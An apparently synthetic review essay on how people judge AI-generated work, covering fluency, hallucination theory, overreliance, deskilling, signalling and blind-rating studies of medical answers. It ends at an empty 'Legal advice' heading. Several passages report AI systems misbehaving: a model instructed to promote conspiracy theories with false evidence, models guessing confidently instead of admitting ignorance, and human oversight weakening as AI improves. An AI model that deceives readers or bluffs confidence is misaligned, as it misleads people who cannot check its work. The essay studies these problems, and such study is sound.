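# Public trust in AI-generated work: apparent competence, actual competence and the effect on human skills

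## What it means for AI work to look competent

AI systems now produce much of the writing, advice, code and analysis that people receive, and many of these people have to decide whether to trust this work without being able to check it. Psychologists, computer scientists, economists and education researchers have studied how people make that decision, when they get it wrong, and whether relying on AI weakens the knowledge they need to judge well.

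*Specious Content and the Need for Experts* (Boyd, 2023) describes an image on Twitter that looked like a photograph of a woman in a kimono. Boyd, a philosopher who knows little about kimonos, thought it looked fine. The person who posted it, a self-described kimono consultant, pointed out that it was AI-generated and full of mistakes. The fabric hung wrongly, the folds were in the wrong places and bits of cloth jutted out of nowhere. Worst of all, the woman wore the kimono in a style reserved for the dead, presumably with the right side folded over the left, the reverse of how living wearers fold it.

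AI-generated text can also look competent while containing subtle errors. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored answers to 22 of those questions by hand for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in late 2026. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation around the more sensitive civic questions. But some answers gave outdated facts as current, and some presented the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied throughout the country. A reader in Wales who is given England's rule would see nothing in the sentence to show that it doesn't apply to them.

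### The terms

*Fluency* is how smoothly a text reads, whether or not what it says is true. The equivalent in a picture is its photographic finish. *Apparent competence* is how expert a piece of work seems to the person judging it, so it varies with the judge. The kimono picture seemed very expert to Boyd and not at all expert to the consultant. *Actual competence* is how well the work does when someone checks it against facts, tests or results, and for the picture it was the same whoever was looking.

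If a museum employee had put the picture in a brochure, that would have been *overreliance*, which means accepting AI output that is wrong. *Calibration* is the match between confidence in an answer and how often such answers are right. The employee's calibration would be poor if they felt 95% sure of such pictures and only half turned out right. If the brochure went to a colleague who had to start again, it would be *workslop*, AI-generated work content that looks finished but does not advance the task.

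Before image generators, a convincing photograph of this kind required a real kimono and usually someone who could dress a model in it. The photograph was a *costly signal*, a sign of ability that is informative because it is harder to produce without that ability. A well-argued cover letter used to work in much the same way.

Boyd kept the same opinion of the picture after learning that AI had made it, but other people often change theirs. The *disclosure penalty* is the drop in people's ratings of a work or its author when they learn that the author used AI.

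### How a language model produces text

The kimono came from an image generator, but the language models behind chatbots can also produce polished work that is inaccurate, and the way they work explains much of this. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Engineers build one in two stages. In pretraining, they run a very large body of writing through it and adjust its internal numbers until it gives high probability to the words that actually come next. In post-training, they adjust it further to produce answers that score well with people or on automatic tests. One common method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that human judges prefer.

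A trained model answers a question by computing a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It selects a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. Many recent models write out long working before they answer, and some can search the web or run code, which gives them something to check their answers against. These models still generate their text one token at a time.

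Style is the easy part of this, statistically speaking. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur in millions of sentences. A private individual's birthday follows no pattern at all and may appear once in the training text, or never. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this contrast into a theorem. They imagine a sorting test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are plausible errors picked at random. Let *m* be the share that the model's own probabilities would sort wrongly, and *e* the rate at which the model generates errors. Then

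*e* ≥ 2*m* − *V*/*E* − *δ*

where *V*/*E* is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible false ones, and *δ* is a calibration gap that pretraining normally makes small. For a birthday, *V*/*E* is 1/364. If the model has learned nothing about the person, sorting is a coin flip, *m* is close to one half, and *e* is close to 1: a model that has to name a date will nearly always name a wrong one. For spelling, *m* is close to zero and the bound permits almost perfect output. One consequence is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if the training text contains no errors.

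The theorem allows a model to avoid errors by answering "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training tends to discourage this. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for admitting ignorance, so a guess never scores lower than "I don't know". In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for the day and month of Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all in the requested format and all wrong. Training on human ratings (RLHF) can also discourage admitting ignorance, because raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out. However, Kalai and colleagues also cite studies in which RLHF reduced false statements.

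In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi compares a language model to a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but never encountered a body, and argues that a model "cannot represent truth in the first place". That looks too strong. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives several reasons why models state falsehoods, but also cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, so they carry some usable information about when they are likely to be wrong. A language model's answer can still be well written and inaccurate. How often this happens has to be measured, and it changes with each generation of models.

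### Three questions about judging AI work

Discussions of trust in AI often treat three different skills as one: recognizing that AI made something, judging whether it is good, and acting on it wisely. A person can have any one of these skills without the others.

404 Media reported on a study in which 948 people in the UK compared public figures' answers on the BBC programme *Question Time* with AI imitations of those figures, and rated the imitations as more authentic. The participants failed to recognise which answers came from a machine, but the result doesn't show whether the imitations were good answers. Boyd, by contrast, knew where the picture came from but still could not see what was wrong with it, while the consultant would have objected to the same folds in a photograph of a real person.

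People can also notice a fault without acting well on it. *EduPanel* (2026) tested a system in which three AI agents rate videos of teachers at work. Experts saw its ratings, some of which contained planted errors, and could revise their own. They distinguished good outputs from bad fairly well, flagging 44% of the planted errors and only 10% of the correct outputs. Yet they were no more likely to revise their own ratings when the AI was right (17% of cases) than when it was wrong (21%). The low rate of revision isn't a fault in itself, since keeping one's own rating is often the right response to a bad suggestion.

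People can also act wisely without being able to judge the work at all. Boyd advises them to stop checking pictures for odd fingers and ask somebody who knows the subject.

### Who counts as a credulous audience

A *credulous audience* consists of people who accept work because they lack the knowledge, time or motive to check it. The term does not imply that they lack intelligence. Boyd, who has a doctorate, was briefly part of such an audience on Twitter.

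Experimental evidence supports drawing the line there. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The model was told to argue either for or against the theory and was allowed to lie. Both versions shifted average belief substantially, and participants rated the model that promoted the conspiracy as more informative. The paper also cites earlier findings that people are not gullible in general and respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones. Both results can be explained if participants weighed the arguments sensibly but trusted the evidence in them without checking it. Instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, which suggests that much of its persuasiveness had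 come from false evidence.

People who know a subject judge work about it differently. In an informal exercise described by USC Annenberg, participants had to sort true from false in material about climate change. Those who followed the subject got all seven right, while the others got two at most, and some got none. This was not a controlled test, but the gap is what one would expect from the definition.

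Experts have gaps in their knowledge too. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* observes that a clinician with long general experience may have a weak or missing mental template for a particular presentation. The clinician then reads the AI's suggestion for that patient much as Boyd looked at the kimono.

### Losing a skill and never forming one

If checking depends on knowledge, it matters whether AI use erodes that knowledge. *Deskilling* is the loss of an ability a person once had. A student who lets AI do the reasoning from the start never develops the ability, which medical writers call "never-skilling". *AI In Dental Education* places never-skilling in formative training and describes deskilling as a risk for established clinicians. Medical writers also use the term "mis-skilling" for learning a faulty way of reasoning by accepting wrong AI output, which can happen at any stage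 of a career.

Researchers study each of these by measuring *unassisted performance*, how well a person does a task without AI. A low score alone doesn't show whether the person lost the skill or never learned it. To identify deskilling, researchers need the same person's earlier score, or at least a comparable group who kept working without AI. To identify a skill that never formed, they need a comparison with learners who studied the same material without AI. The remedies also differ, since an out-of-practice radiologist needs a refresher and a trainee who never learned to read a scan needs teaching.

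### What changes when AI is usually right

In late 2026, language models contribute to computer-checked proofs on some of the hardest problems in mathematics, and they also do well on simple tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, chosen because earlier models got them wrong. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Individual people with pen and paper answered 90.8% correctly on a subset of the same questions.

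Consistency was lower. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and the top five models answered every variant correctly on all four tries in an average of 85.8% of groups. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. The remaining errors were often hard to spot. Across all 18 models, 40% of the failures were off by one or had a single wrong element. Anthropic's models expressed doubt in 39% of their failures, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Models tended to do better on the kinds of question that people found harder (a rank correlation of −0.64), so a person's sense of where mistakes are likely is a poor guide to where a model makes them. About three-quarters of the wrong answers involved misreading an image, so these figures are weaker evidence about prose.

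Rare errors are also harder to catch because people more often miss things that seldom appear, an effect that predates AI. Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in images. When the share of images containing a target was cut from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls it stubborn. The numbers may not carry over from visual search to reading a legal memo, but they illustrate what is at stake. If half of 1,000 pieces of AI work contain an error and the reader misses 7% of those errors, 35 get through. If 1% contain an error and the reader misses 30%, 3 get through. The reader with the better AI is far better off and right to trust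 it more, even though each error is about four times as likely to get through.

Volume can undo some of that gain. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a review agency halves its error rate, but AI-assisted applicants send it three times as many applications, so harmful approvals rise by half. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's economic analysis, in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, implies that keeping human checkers vigilant costs more as the AI improves. The researcher Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, whose work Harvard D3 summarises, calls the lapse in vigilance "falling asleep at the wheel". Human review also leaves behind the kind of errors that humans do not spot, because reviewers remove the ones they can see. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes this point about AI-written research.

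### What each kind of study can show

Experiments assign people to conditions at random, so they can show that one thing caused another. They can also show when people misjudge their own performance. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, gave people a new display for reviewing the work of AI agents. Users found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve. However, experimental settings can differ from ordinary work. In *EduPanel*, 312 of the 1,272 expert ratings behind the revision figures, about a quarter, concerned a planted error. Few people who use a good model at work meet errors that often, so if people miss more errors when errors are rare, laboratory catch rates overstate how many they would catch at work. Each experiment also tests only the models available at the time,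 so its results may not hold for later ones.

Surveys reach large, representative groups and are the best source on what people believe and say they do. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. They found that awareness of AI mistakes was high and that many respondents reported checking for them. But a survey cannot establish how often people actually check or whether they find any mistakes when they do. For example, a survey of the users in the display experiment would have recorded an improvement.

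Records from before and after AI writing tools arrived, such as job applications and published papers, capture real decisions by people with a stake in the outcome. They rarely show who used AI, and other things changed in the same years, so a change in the records may have several causes.

The kimono picture is a single case, so it shows that a convincing image can be wrong in ways most viewers will never notice, but not how common such images are. Cases like this also become known only when someone catches the mistake, so they exclude errors that nobody has noticed.

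## Why readers take good writing as a sign of expertise

Readers who cannot check a piece of work have to judge it by something else, and the quality of the writing is usually the first thing they notice. Philosophy, sociology, psychology and economics each offer an account of why readers rely on writing quality. Scholars developed all four with human authors in mind, so some parts may not hold when a machine can write well about almost anything.

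### Choosing between experts without being one

In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, studied a harder version of this problem. Two people who both claim expertise disagree, and a novice with no usable opinions on the subject has to decide whom to believe. An expert, in Goldman's sense, has a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to answer new questions about it. Novices might look for five kinds of evidence:

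- the arguments that the two experts give
- agreement from other experts
- other experts' assessments of the two, including degrees and licences
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Novices find it hard to judge experts by their arguments, which consist largely of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot assess. But if one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, Goldman takes that as some evidence that the first knows more. Quick and smooth replies are much weaker evidence, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have the same "stylistic polish" without the knowledge. Goldman also cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns that demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it.

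Smooth writing is even weaker evidence of expertise when it comes from a language model, because the model can produce an orderly reply to any objection within seconds, whether or not it is reliable on the subject. Novices can still check the parts of an argument that need no expertise, such as whether a cited court case exists. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues against such text for a different reason, which is that readers care about the thinking behind words and a model has no mind to hear from. That may be a good reason not to pass off a model's text as one's own, but a novice who wants to know whether a conclusion is right doesn't first have to settle whether the model thinks.

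Agreement is useful only under a condition that Goldman derives from Bayes' rule. Suppose that X and Y both believe a claim *H*. Y's belief adds to the evidence from X's only if

P(Y believes *H* | X believes *H*, *H* true) > P(Y believes *H* | X believes *H*, *H* false)

A guru's followers fail this condition because they agree with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so the agreement of even a thousand followers adds no evidence to the guru's own opinion. In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The inequality itself is ordinary probability theory, but it is still an open question how often people who copy one another satisfy it.

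Asking a chatbot the same question twice provides a little independent evidence. This would have exposed DeepSeek-V3's guesses about Kalai's birthday, because the model gave a different date each time, but it cannot expose a mistake that a model makes every time. A model from another company is a better check, though probably not a fully independent one, because developers train on much of the same text. A colleague's agreement adds no evidence if the colleague got the answer from the same chatbot.

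Exam results also reveal less about a model's abilities than about a person's. A medical degree is evidence of skills beyond those tested in the exams, because people who can answer the exam questions can usually do many related things. Even the best models missed a few of the elementary questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, so a model's success on a hard exam doesn't guarantee success on every easy task. Test results are still useful to a novice whose own task closely resembles the test.

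Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs to show how interests can distort expert opinion. In that study, 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A language model earns no consulting fees, but its developer wants satisfied customers and may train the model on their approval. A novice can easily find out who owns a model, but it is much harder to see how the owner's interests affected a particular answer.

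In Goldman's view, track records may be the novice's best evidence of expertise, and they are also the evidence that applies best when the expert is a machine. Almost nobody can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing in the street there on that day will know. Similarly, someone who cannot repair an air conditioner can tell whether it works afterwards, and someone who cannot write code can often tell whether a program does what they asked, at least on the cases they try. However, a track record applies only to the version of the model that produced it, and much written work, such as a history essay, has no visible outcome to check it against. Goldman's account therefore suggests that people will judge AI best where results show up quickly and worst where they have only the text.

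*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and proposes giving up on the problem. That seems more reasonable for a single courtroom clash between two strangers than for a tool someone uses every day, because daily use builds a track record.

### Talking like an expert and doing the work

The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes people with *interactional expertise*, who can talk about a specialist field as its members do, from people with *contributory expertise*, who can do its work. Collins spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves and learned to discuss their research with them, though he couldn't carry it out. Among humans, such talk gives a novice fair evidence of contact with real experts, because people normally learn it by spending years in their company, whereas a language model learns it from text.

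Collins argues that human intelligence belongs to societies rather than to individual brains. Cardiff Met's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026) describes a paper in which he, Simon Thorne and two colleagues apply this idea to language models. They list 13 weaknesses, including poor self-reflection, failures in dealing with people and simple technical mistakes, and trace them to where models get their information. Children acquire what they call a "classroom sensibility", which means learning when evidence is sufficient and when to admit that they don't know. Models, they argue, have no such upbringing and work under a "response imperative", a tendency to answer whether or not they have a reliable basis for doing so.

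The tendency is real, but it varies more than this explanation suggests. When models failed questions in that exam, Anthropic's expressed doubt far more often than OpenAI's, though even Anthropic's gave no warning in most of their failures. Differences in training must account for much of the gap between the two companies' models.

*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) compares how scientists build knowledge with how models gather data. It uses the Monty Hall problem, a famous puzzle in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that hides no prize, and the contestant does better to switch. Collins and Thorne wrote a new version and gave it to a panel of people and a panel of models, and the responses of the two panels differed starkly. Collins and Thorne expect the models to match people again soon, and conclude that the intelligence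 lies in the humans.

*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* also describes "overshadowing", in which one body of discussion becomes so dominant that models miss a small change in the question, even when the change makes the usual answer nonsensical. For example, if the doors in the Monty Hall problem are made of glass, the contestant can see the prize, and the standard advice to switch makes no sense. A model's answer giving that advice would be as well written as ever, so a reader who did not notice the glass would have no reason to doubt it.

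Collins's account thus predicts that models will make errors on questions that closely resemble famous ones and in trades whose members know things they have never written down. Individual examples go out of date quickly, because newer models often correctly answer questions that earlier ones got wrong. In some fields where the work consists of text, such as programming and mathematics, models now do the work itself, and the gap between describing the work and doing it has narrowed a great deal. The distinction matters more for advice on dressing someone in a kimono or fixing a boiler, where a model can convincingly describe a procedure that no one has tried.

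### Ease of reading

Psychologists use "fluency" to mean how easily a person takes something in. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists many things that affect it, including the contrast between text and background, the print font, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent. These have little to do with whether a statement is true.

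How easy a statement is to read can affect whether people believe it. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile". Some were in colours that were easy to read against the white screen, such as red, and others were in colours that were harder to read, such as yellow. Students judged the hard-to-read statements true at about the rate expected from guessing, and the easy-to-read ones true significantly more often. Reber and Schwarz concluded that ease of reading affects whether people judge a statement true, independently of how often they have seen it before.

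The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations, whereas the effect of repeating a statement is typically around 0.49. Colour is also very different from prose style. But wording can matter too. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes an experiment in which people found aphorisms truer when they rhymed. For example, they found "Birds of a feather flock together" truer than "Birds of a feather flock conjointly".

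In a more famous demonstration, from 1973, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired an actor to test whether an impressive enough lecture could leave experienced students satisfied that they had learned, even if the content was meaningless (Knight, 1977, *The Dr. Fox Effect*). In Armstrong's (1980) account, the actor, "Dr Fox", had a distinguished look and an invented biography, and spoke for an hour on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". The talk mixed double talk, false logic, contradictions and irrelevant jokes. The 55 listeners, who included psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers, found it clear and stimulating, and none realised it was nonsense.

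Later work suggests that the Dr Fox lecture doesn't prove that style can pass for substance, although people often cite it as proof. Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original video to several new samples of students, who again rated it favourably. When asked directly about learning, however, the students said they had enjoyed the lecture but did not believe they had learned from it.

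Discover's *Boys and girls, please open your textbooks to page 69* reproduces the summary of another follow-up, in which 207 students rated lectures that varied in both content and delivery. Students gave engaging lectures similar ratings however much content they had, and their ratings tracked the amount of content only when the delivery was dull. Students who saw the engaging delivery also scored higher on a 26-item test. If readers behave like these students, the main danger of uniformly polished AI text is that they will stop noticing differences in substance.

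Many writers try to impress with long words. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, polled 110 Stanford undergraduates, and 86.4% admitted using complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. Oppenheimer also took personal statements from applicants to graduate school and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. Student readers gave the originals an average of 0.67 and the rewritten versions −2.1, on a scale from −7 (confident rejection) to 7 (confident acceptance).

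Badly chosen synonyms could explain that result, so Oppenheimer also replaced the long words in a sociology abstract with shorter ones. Readers rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 out of 7, against 4.26 for the original. These findings contradict the students' theory of how to look clever, but they fit the psychology of fluency, because long words make a text harder to read. A hard-to-read font also lowered the author's rated intelligence, from 4.50 to 4.04. The evidence that ease of reading explains these ratings is weaker. Oppenheimer tested this explanation statistically in three of the five experiments and got a reliable result in one. All five used small samples of Stanford students. Still, they suggest that a chatbot doesn't need grand vocabulary to seem expert, and that plain, orderly explanation may work better.

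In the last experiment, Oppenheimer gave 27 readers either a clean copy of an essay or a faded one from a printer that was low on toner. This time the version that was harder to read did better. Its readers rated the author's intelligence at 5.0, against 4.0 for the clean copy. Oppenheimer's explanation is that readers could see why the page was hard to read, tried to allow for it and overcorrected. In earlier work, he had found that people overcorrected for ease in a similar way when they judged how common surnames were. Overcorrection may be one source of the disclosure penalty. Readers who learn that AI smoothed a text may lower their rating by more than the smoothness had raised it.

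### Good writing as a costly signal

Economists can explain trust in good writing without assuming that readers are biased. Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market concerned education, but a polished cover letter works in much the same way. Suppose that an employer pays 1 to ordinary workers and 2 to those who seem able, and cannot observe ability directly. A polished letter takes an able applicant 0.75 worth of effort and a less able one 1.5. It raises pay by 1, so only the able applicant finds it worth writing. The employer can then rely on the letter, even if the job involves no writing. In general, a signal separates the two groups when

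cost to the able < gain from seeming able < cost to the less able

In *When trusted signals collapse*, Stafford borrows a simpler condition from evolutionary theory. A signal stays reliable only if faking it takes more effort than sending it honestly. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. If AI cuts the effort by 90% for everyone, the effort of writing the letter falls to 0.075 for able applicants and 0.15 for the others. Faking still takes twice the effort, but both groups now gain by sending the letter, so the employer learns nothing from it. Stafford describes a study of a freelancing site where written proposals seem to have lost their value in this way.

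Real signals are never so clean, since some competent people write badly and some incompetent people write well. Bayes' rule handles these mixed cases:

P(competent | polished) = P(polished | competent) × P(competent) / P(polished)

Suppose that half of a group of 200 authors are competent, and that 80% of the competent authors and 20% of the others write polished text. A polished text then has an 80% chance of coming from a competent author, since 80 competent authors and 20 others write that way. If AI raises the two rates to 95% and 90%, 95 competent authors and 90 others write polished text, and the chance falls to 51%, barely above the 50% a reader would assume before seeing any text. Unpolished writing also becomes less informative. The chance that its author is competent rises from 20% to 33%, although only 15 of the 200 authors still write that way. The numbers are illustrative, but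 any change that brings the two rates close together will have the same effect.

Spence's account and the psychology of fluency lead to different predictions. If readers treat polish as a signal of expertise, they should stop rewarding it once they realise how little effort it now takes, and rely instead on something that is still hard to fake, such as a short trial job. Polish should continue to sway readers who respond to the ease of reading itself, perhaps even when they know that a machine made the text easy to read.

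### When the AI is usually right

The calculation about polished text concerns the author's competence, but often a reader only wants to know whether the work is right. Better AI can make the work that readers accept more reliable, even as it makes errors harder to catch. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers are wrong, and that readers catch half of the errors and never reject a right answer. Out of 1,000 answers they accept 900, of which 100 are wrong, or 11%. Now suppose that a better model gets 2% wrong and that readers catch only a tenth of the errors, because they are less watchful or the mistakes are subtler. They accept 998 answers, of which 18 are wrong, or 1.8%.

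Readers now miss nine in ten errors, up from one in two, but they are still much better off. These numbers are also illustrative. The gain would disappear if AI's better record led people to use it for decisions in which a mistake does more than about six times as much harm.

Reber and Unkelbach offer a more general defence of trusting what reads easily. They count a way of forming beliefs as justified if it gives right answers more often than chance. A statement often feels easy to read because the reader has met it before, and most statements people meet are probably true. In their example, 90% of familiar statements are true, and people judge 60% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones to be true. People are then right 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). This figure stays above 50% as long as more than half of familiar statements are true.

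Part of this defence carries over to AI. Someone who accepts every fluent answer from a model that is right 98% of the time will be right 98% of the time, and it would be odd to call that person gullible. But the accuracy of the model does all the work in that case. Reber and Unkelbach assume, to keep the analysis simple, that repetition makes true and false statements equally easy to process. It follows that

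P(true | fluent) = P(true)

so fluency does not help to separate true statements from false ones among those that a person has already met. They suspect that it does better than this in real life. A fact such as the height of the Great Pyramid has one true value, which people repeat, and countless false values, which they mostly don't. However, a model can state a wrong height in a perfectly smooth sentence, and to a reader who has never heard the right one it will feel just as easy.

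Relying on fluency is therefore reasonable wherever careless writing and careless content still go together. Clumsy wording in an email supposedly from a bank is a good reason for suspicion, though careful wording is no longer much reassurance. People can also learn to treat fluency as a sign of falsehood. In an experiment by Unkelbach, participants first saw statements they knew to be true or false, and the easy-to-read ones were always false. Afterwards, they judged hard-to-read statements true more often than easy ones. Credulous readers rarely get such feedback, because they seldom find out which of the answers they accepted were wrong.

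### Epistemia, a contested diagnosis

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) describe a problem they call *epistemia*, in which "linguistic plausibility substitutes for epistemic evaluation" and people feel that they know something without doing the work of judging it. They consider this a deeper problem than good writing no longer being a reliable sign of expertise. A search engine used to return several documents and leave the reader to compare them, whereas a chatbot returns a single finished answer. They argue that better models would not cure epistemia, because the harm lies in skipping the evaluation, which readers can do even when every answer is correct.

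Their argument rests on a comparison of human and machine judgement in seven stages, from taking in information to weighing values, with a "fault line" between them at each stage. In Scientific American, Quattrociocchi also describes an experiment in which 50 people and six models rated the credibility of news sources and explained their ratings. The models often reached similar conclusions to the people, but their explanations drew on patterns in language, while people referred to facts and experience. The experiment shows that the explanations differed, but it is weaker evidence about how either group reached its ratings, because an explanation may not reveal how a judgement was made.

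Larger models are reasonably well calibrated on some kinds of question, so Quattrociocchi and colleagues overstate their case when they write that models "lack metacognition entirely" and that a model's "I'm not sure" is a linguistic construction and not an internal confidence signal. If a model expresses doubt more often when it is wrong, readers can use that information, whatever produces the doubt.

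Epistemia also has two meanings. In the 2025 paper it is a product of how models are built and "not a psychological quirk", while in Scientific American it is a flaw in how people interpret models. Experiments can test the second meaning by measuring whether, and under what conditions, readers evaluate fluent text less carefully. It is much less clear what evidence could count against the first, because epistemia in that sense persists by definition even when answers are accurate and well calibrated.

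*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) offers a milder view, that models reliably pass on knowledge people have already reasoned out, although they have no access to the reasons. Accepting an answer would then be like accepting an entry in a good encyclopaedia, which is sensible if the source is reliable, even though the reader could not defend the claim. The paper's further claim that a model's performance can be only as good as the knowledge it was trained on is hard to reconcile with models now helping to prove new theorems.

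Cabitza and Colombo (2026) reply most directly in *Beyond Epistemia*, accepting the warning but rejecting the comparison behind it. They object that Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare a person who has instruments, colleagues and institutions with a model without its search tools, its users or the organisations that decide what to do with its output. Individual people also express badly calibrated confidence and rationalise what they already believe, but written records, replication and hostile reviewers make up for much of this. Cabitza and Colombo point out that a telescope does not perceive anything, yet astronomers gain knowledge with it because they have procedures for controlling and contesting the results. On this view, whether someone can trust a fluent answer depends on the task people give the model and on who checks the result before anyone acts on it.

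## Experiments in which people rate work without knowing who made it

In a blind-rating experiment, researchers collect answers to the same questions from people and from an AI system, remove anything that names the author, and ask participants to rate them. Each participant usually sees a random selection in random order. Hiding the author keeps any disclosure penalty out of the ratings, so they reflect the apparent competence of the text itself.

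When readers prefer AI answers without knowing who wrote them, they may have been fooled, or the AI answers may have been better. To tell which, researchers need a measure of actual competence, such as a check by specialists. They also need to compare participants' ratings of good and bad AI answers, which many experiments don't do. Participants can tell good AI work from bad if they rate accurate answers well above inaccurate ones, but not if they rate them alike, even if the AI answers outperform the human ones on average.

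### Medical answers

For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer questions from the public, and had GPT-3 answer each one. Four doctors rated the accuracy of the AI answers, and their ratings put 56% in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group. The researchers then drew 30 answers from each group, plus 30 by HealthTap doctors. They recruited 300 laypeople for three experiments, and 96 of them rated answers blind. Each of the 96 read ten answers and imagined being the patient.

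| | Doctors | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Understood the answer (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

The high-accuracy AI answers scored significantly higher than the doctors' answers for validity, trust and completeness. The low-accuracy AI answers scored slightly higher than the doctors' on every measure, but only the difference in understanding was statistically significant. MIT Media Lab's later summary, *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, says the low-accuracy answers performed "very similarly" to the doctors', which fits these figures.

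The "low accuracy" group included more than wrong answers, so the result doesn't show that laypeople trust dangerous advice as much as a doctor's. An answer went into that group if one doctor called it accurate and the other three said "maybe". The doctors who sorted the answers also seem to have known that they were rating AI. When six other doctors rated the AI and HealthTap answers blind, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Three of the original four, who knew the sources, rated the AI answers significantly lower. Laypeople who rated the AI level with the doctors were therefore close to the blinded doctors' overall view.

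The HealthTap doctors' answers were also easy to improve on in presentation. One reply, to a football player who wanted to tape his fingers, contained several typing errors and an unclosed bracket. Participants found the AI's answers easier to understand, although the three groups of answers did not differ significantly in length or on a standard readability formula.

GPT-3 dates from 2020, before ChatGPT. Shekar and colleagues expect their findings to hold for later models, since these also state falsehoods. The 44% figure surely won't carry over. There is little newer evidence on whether readers still rate good and bad answers much alike. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The laypeople rated all three favourably and similarly. The physicians flagged invented facts in fewer than 1% of answers, so the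 favourable ratings may have been largely deserved. However, laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians scored them as more accurate and complete. With Gemini, laypeople put more trust in the answers that physicians considered more accurate. Fifteen raters are too few to settle the matter. In another study, *But it sounded confident*, chatbot users often, though not always, recognised inaccurate medical advice.

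People who prefer the AI's answer can be right to do so. The review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* reports that raters often found AI answers more complete and helpful than physicians' answers, and that clinicians who checked the AI answers generally found no major harmful errors. However, the extra detail can mislead readers who take length as a sign of care. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's answers to patients averaged 386 words and the physicians' averaged 62, but the length of GPT-5's answers had almost no relationship with their quality.

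*Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared physicians with ChatGPT on real requests for advice about drug treatment. Evaluators at beginner, advanced and expert level preferred the physicians' answers in 69, 68 and 70 of 70 cases. Beginners reported factual errors in 32 of ChatGPT's answers and experts in 39, though the evaluators agreed poorly about which answers contained errors. Beginners and experts also rated the physicians' language higher.

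### Legal advice

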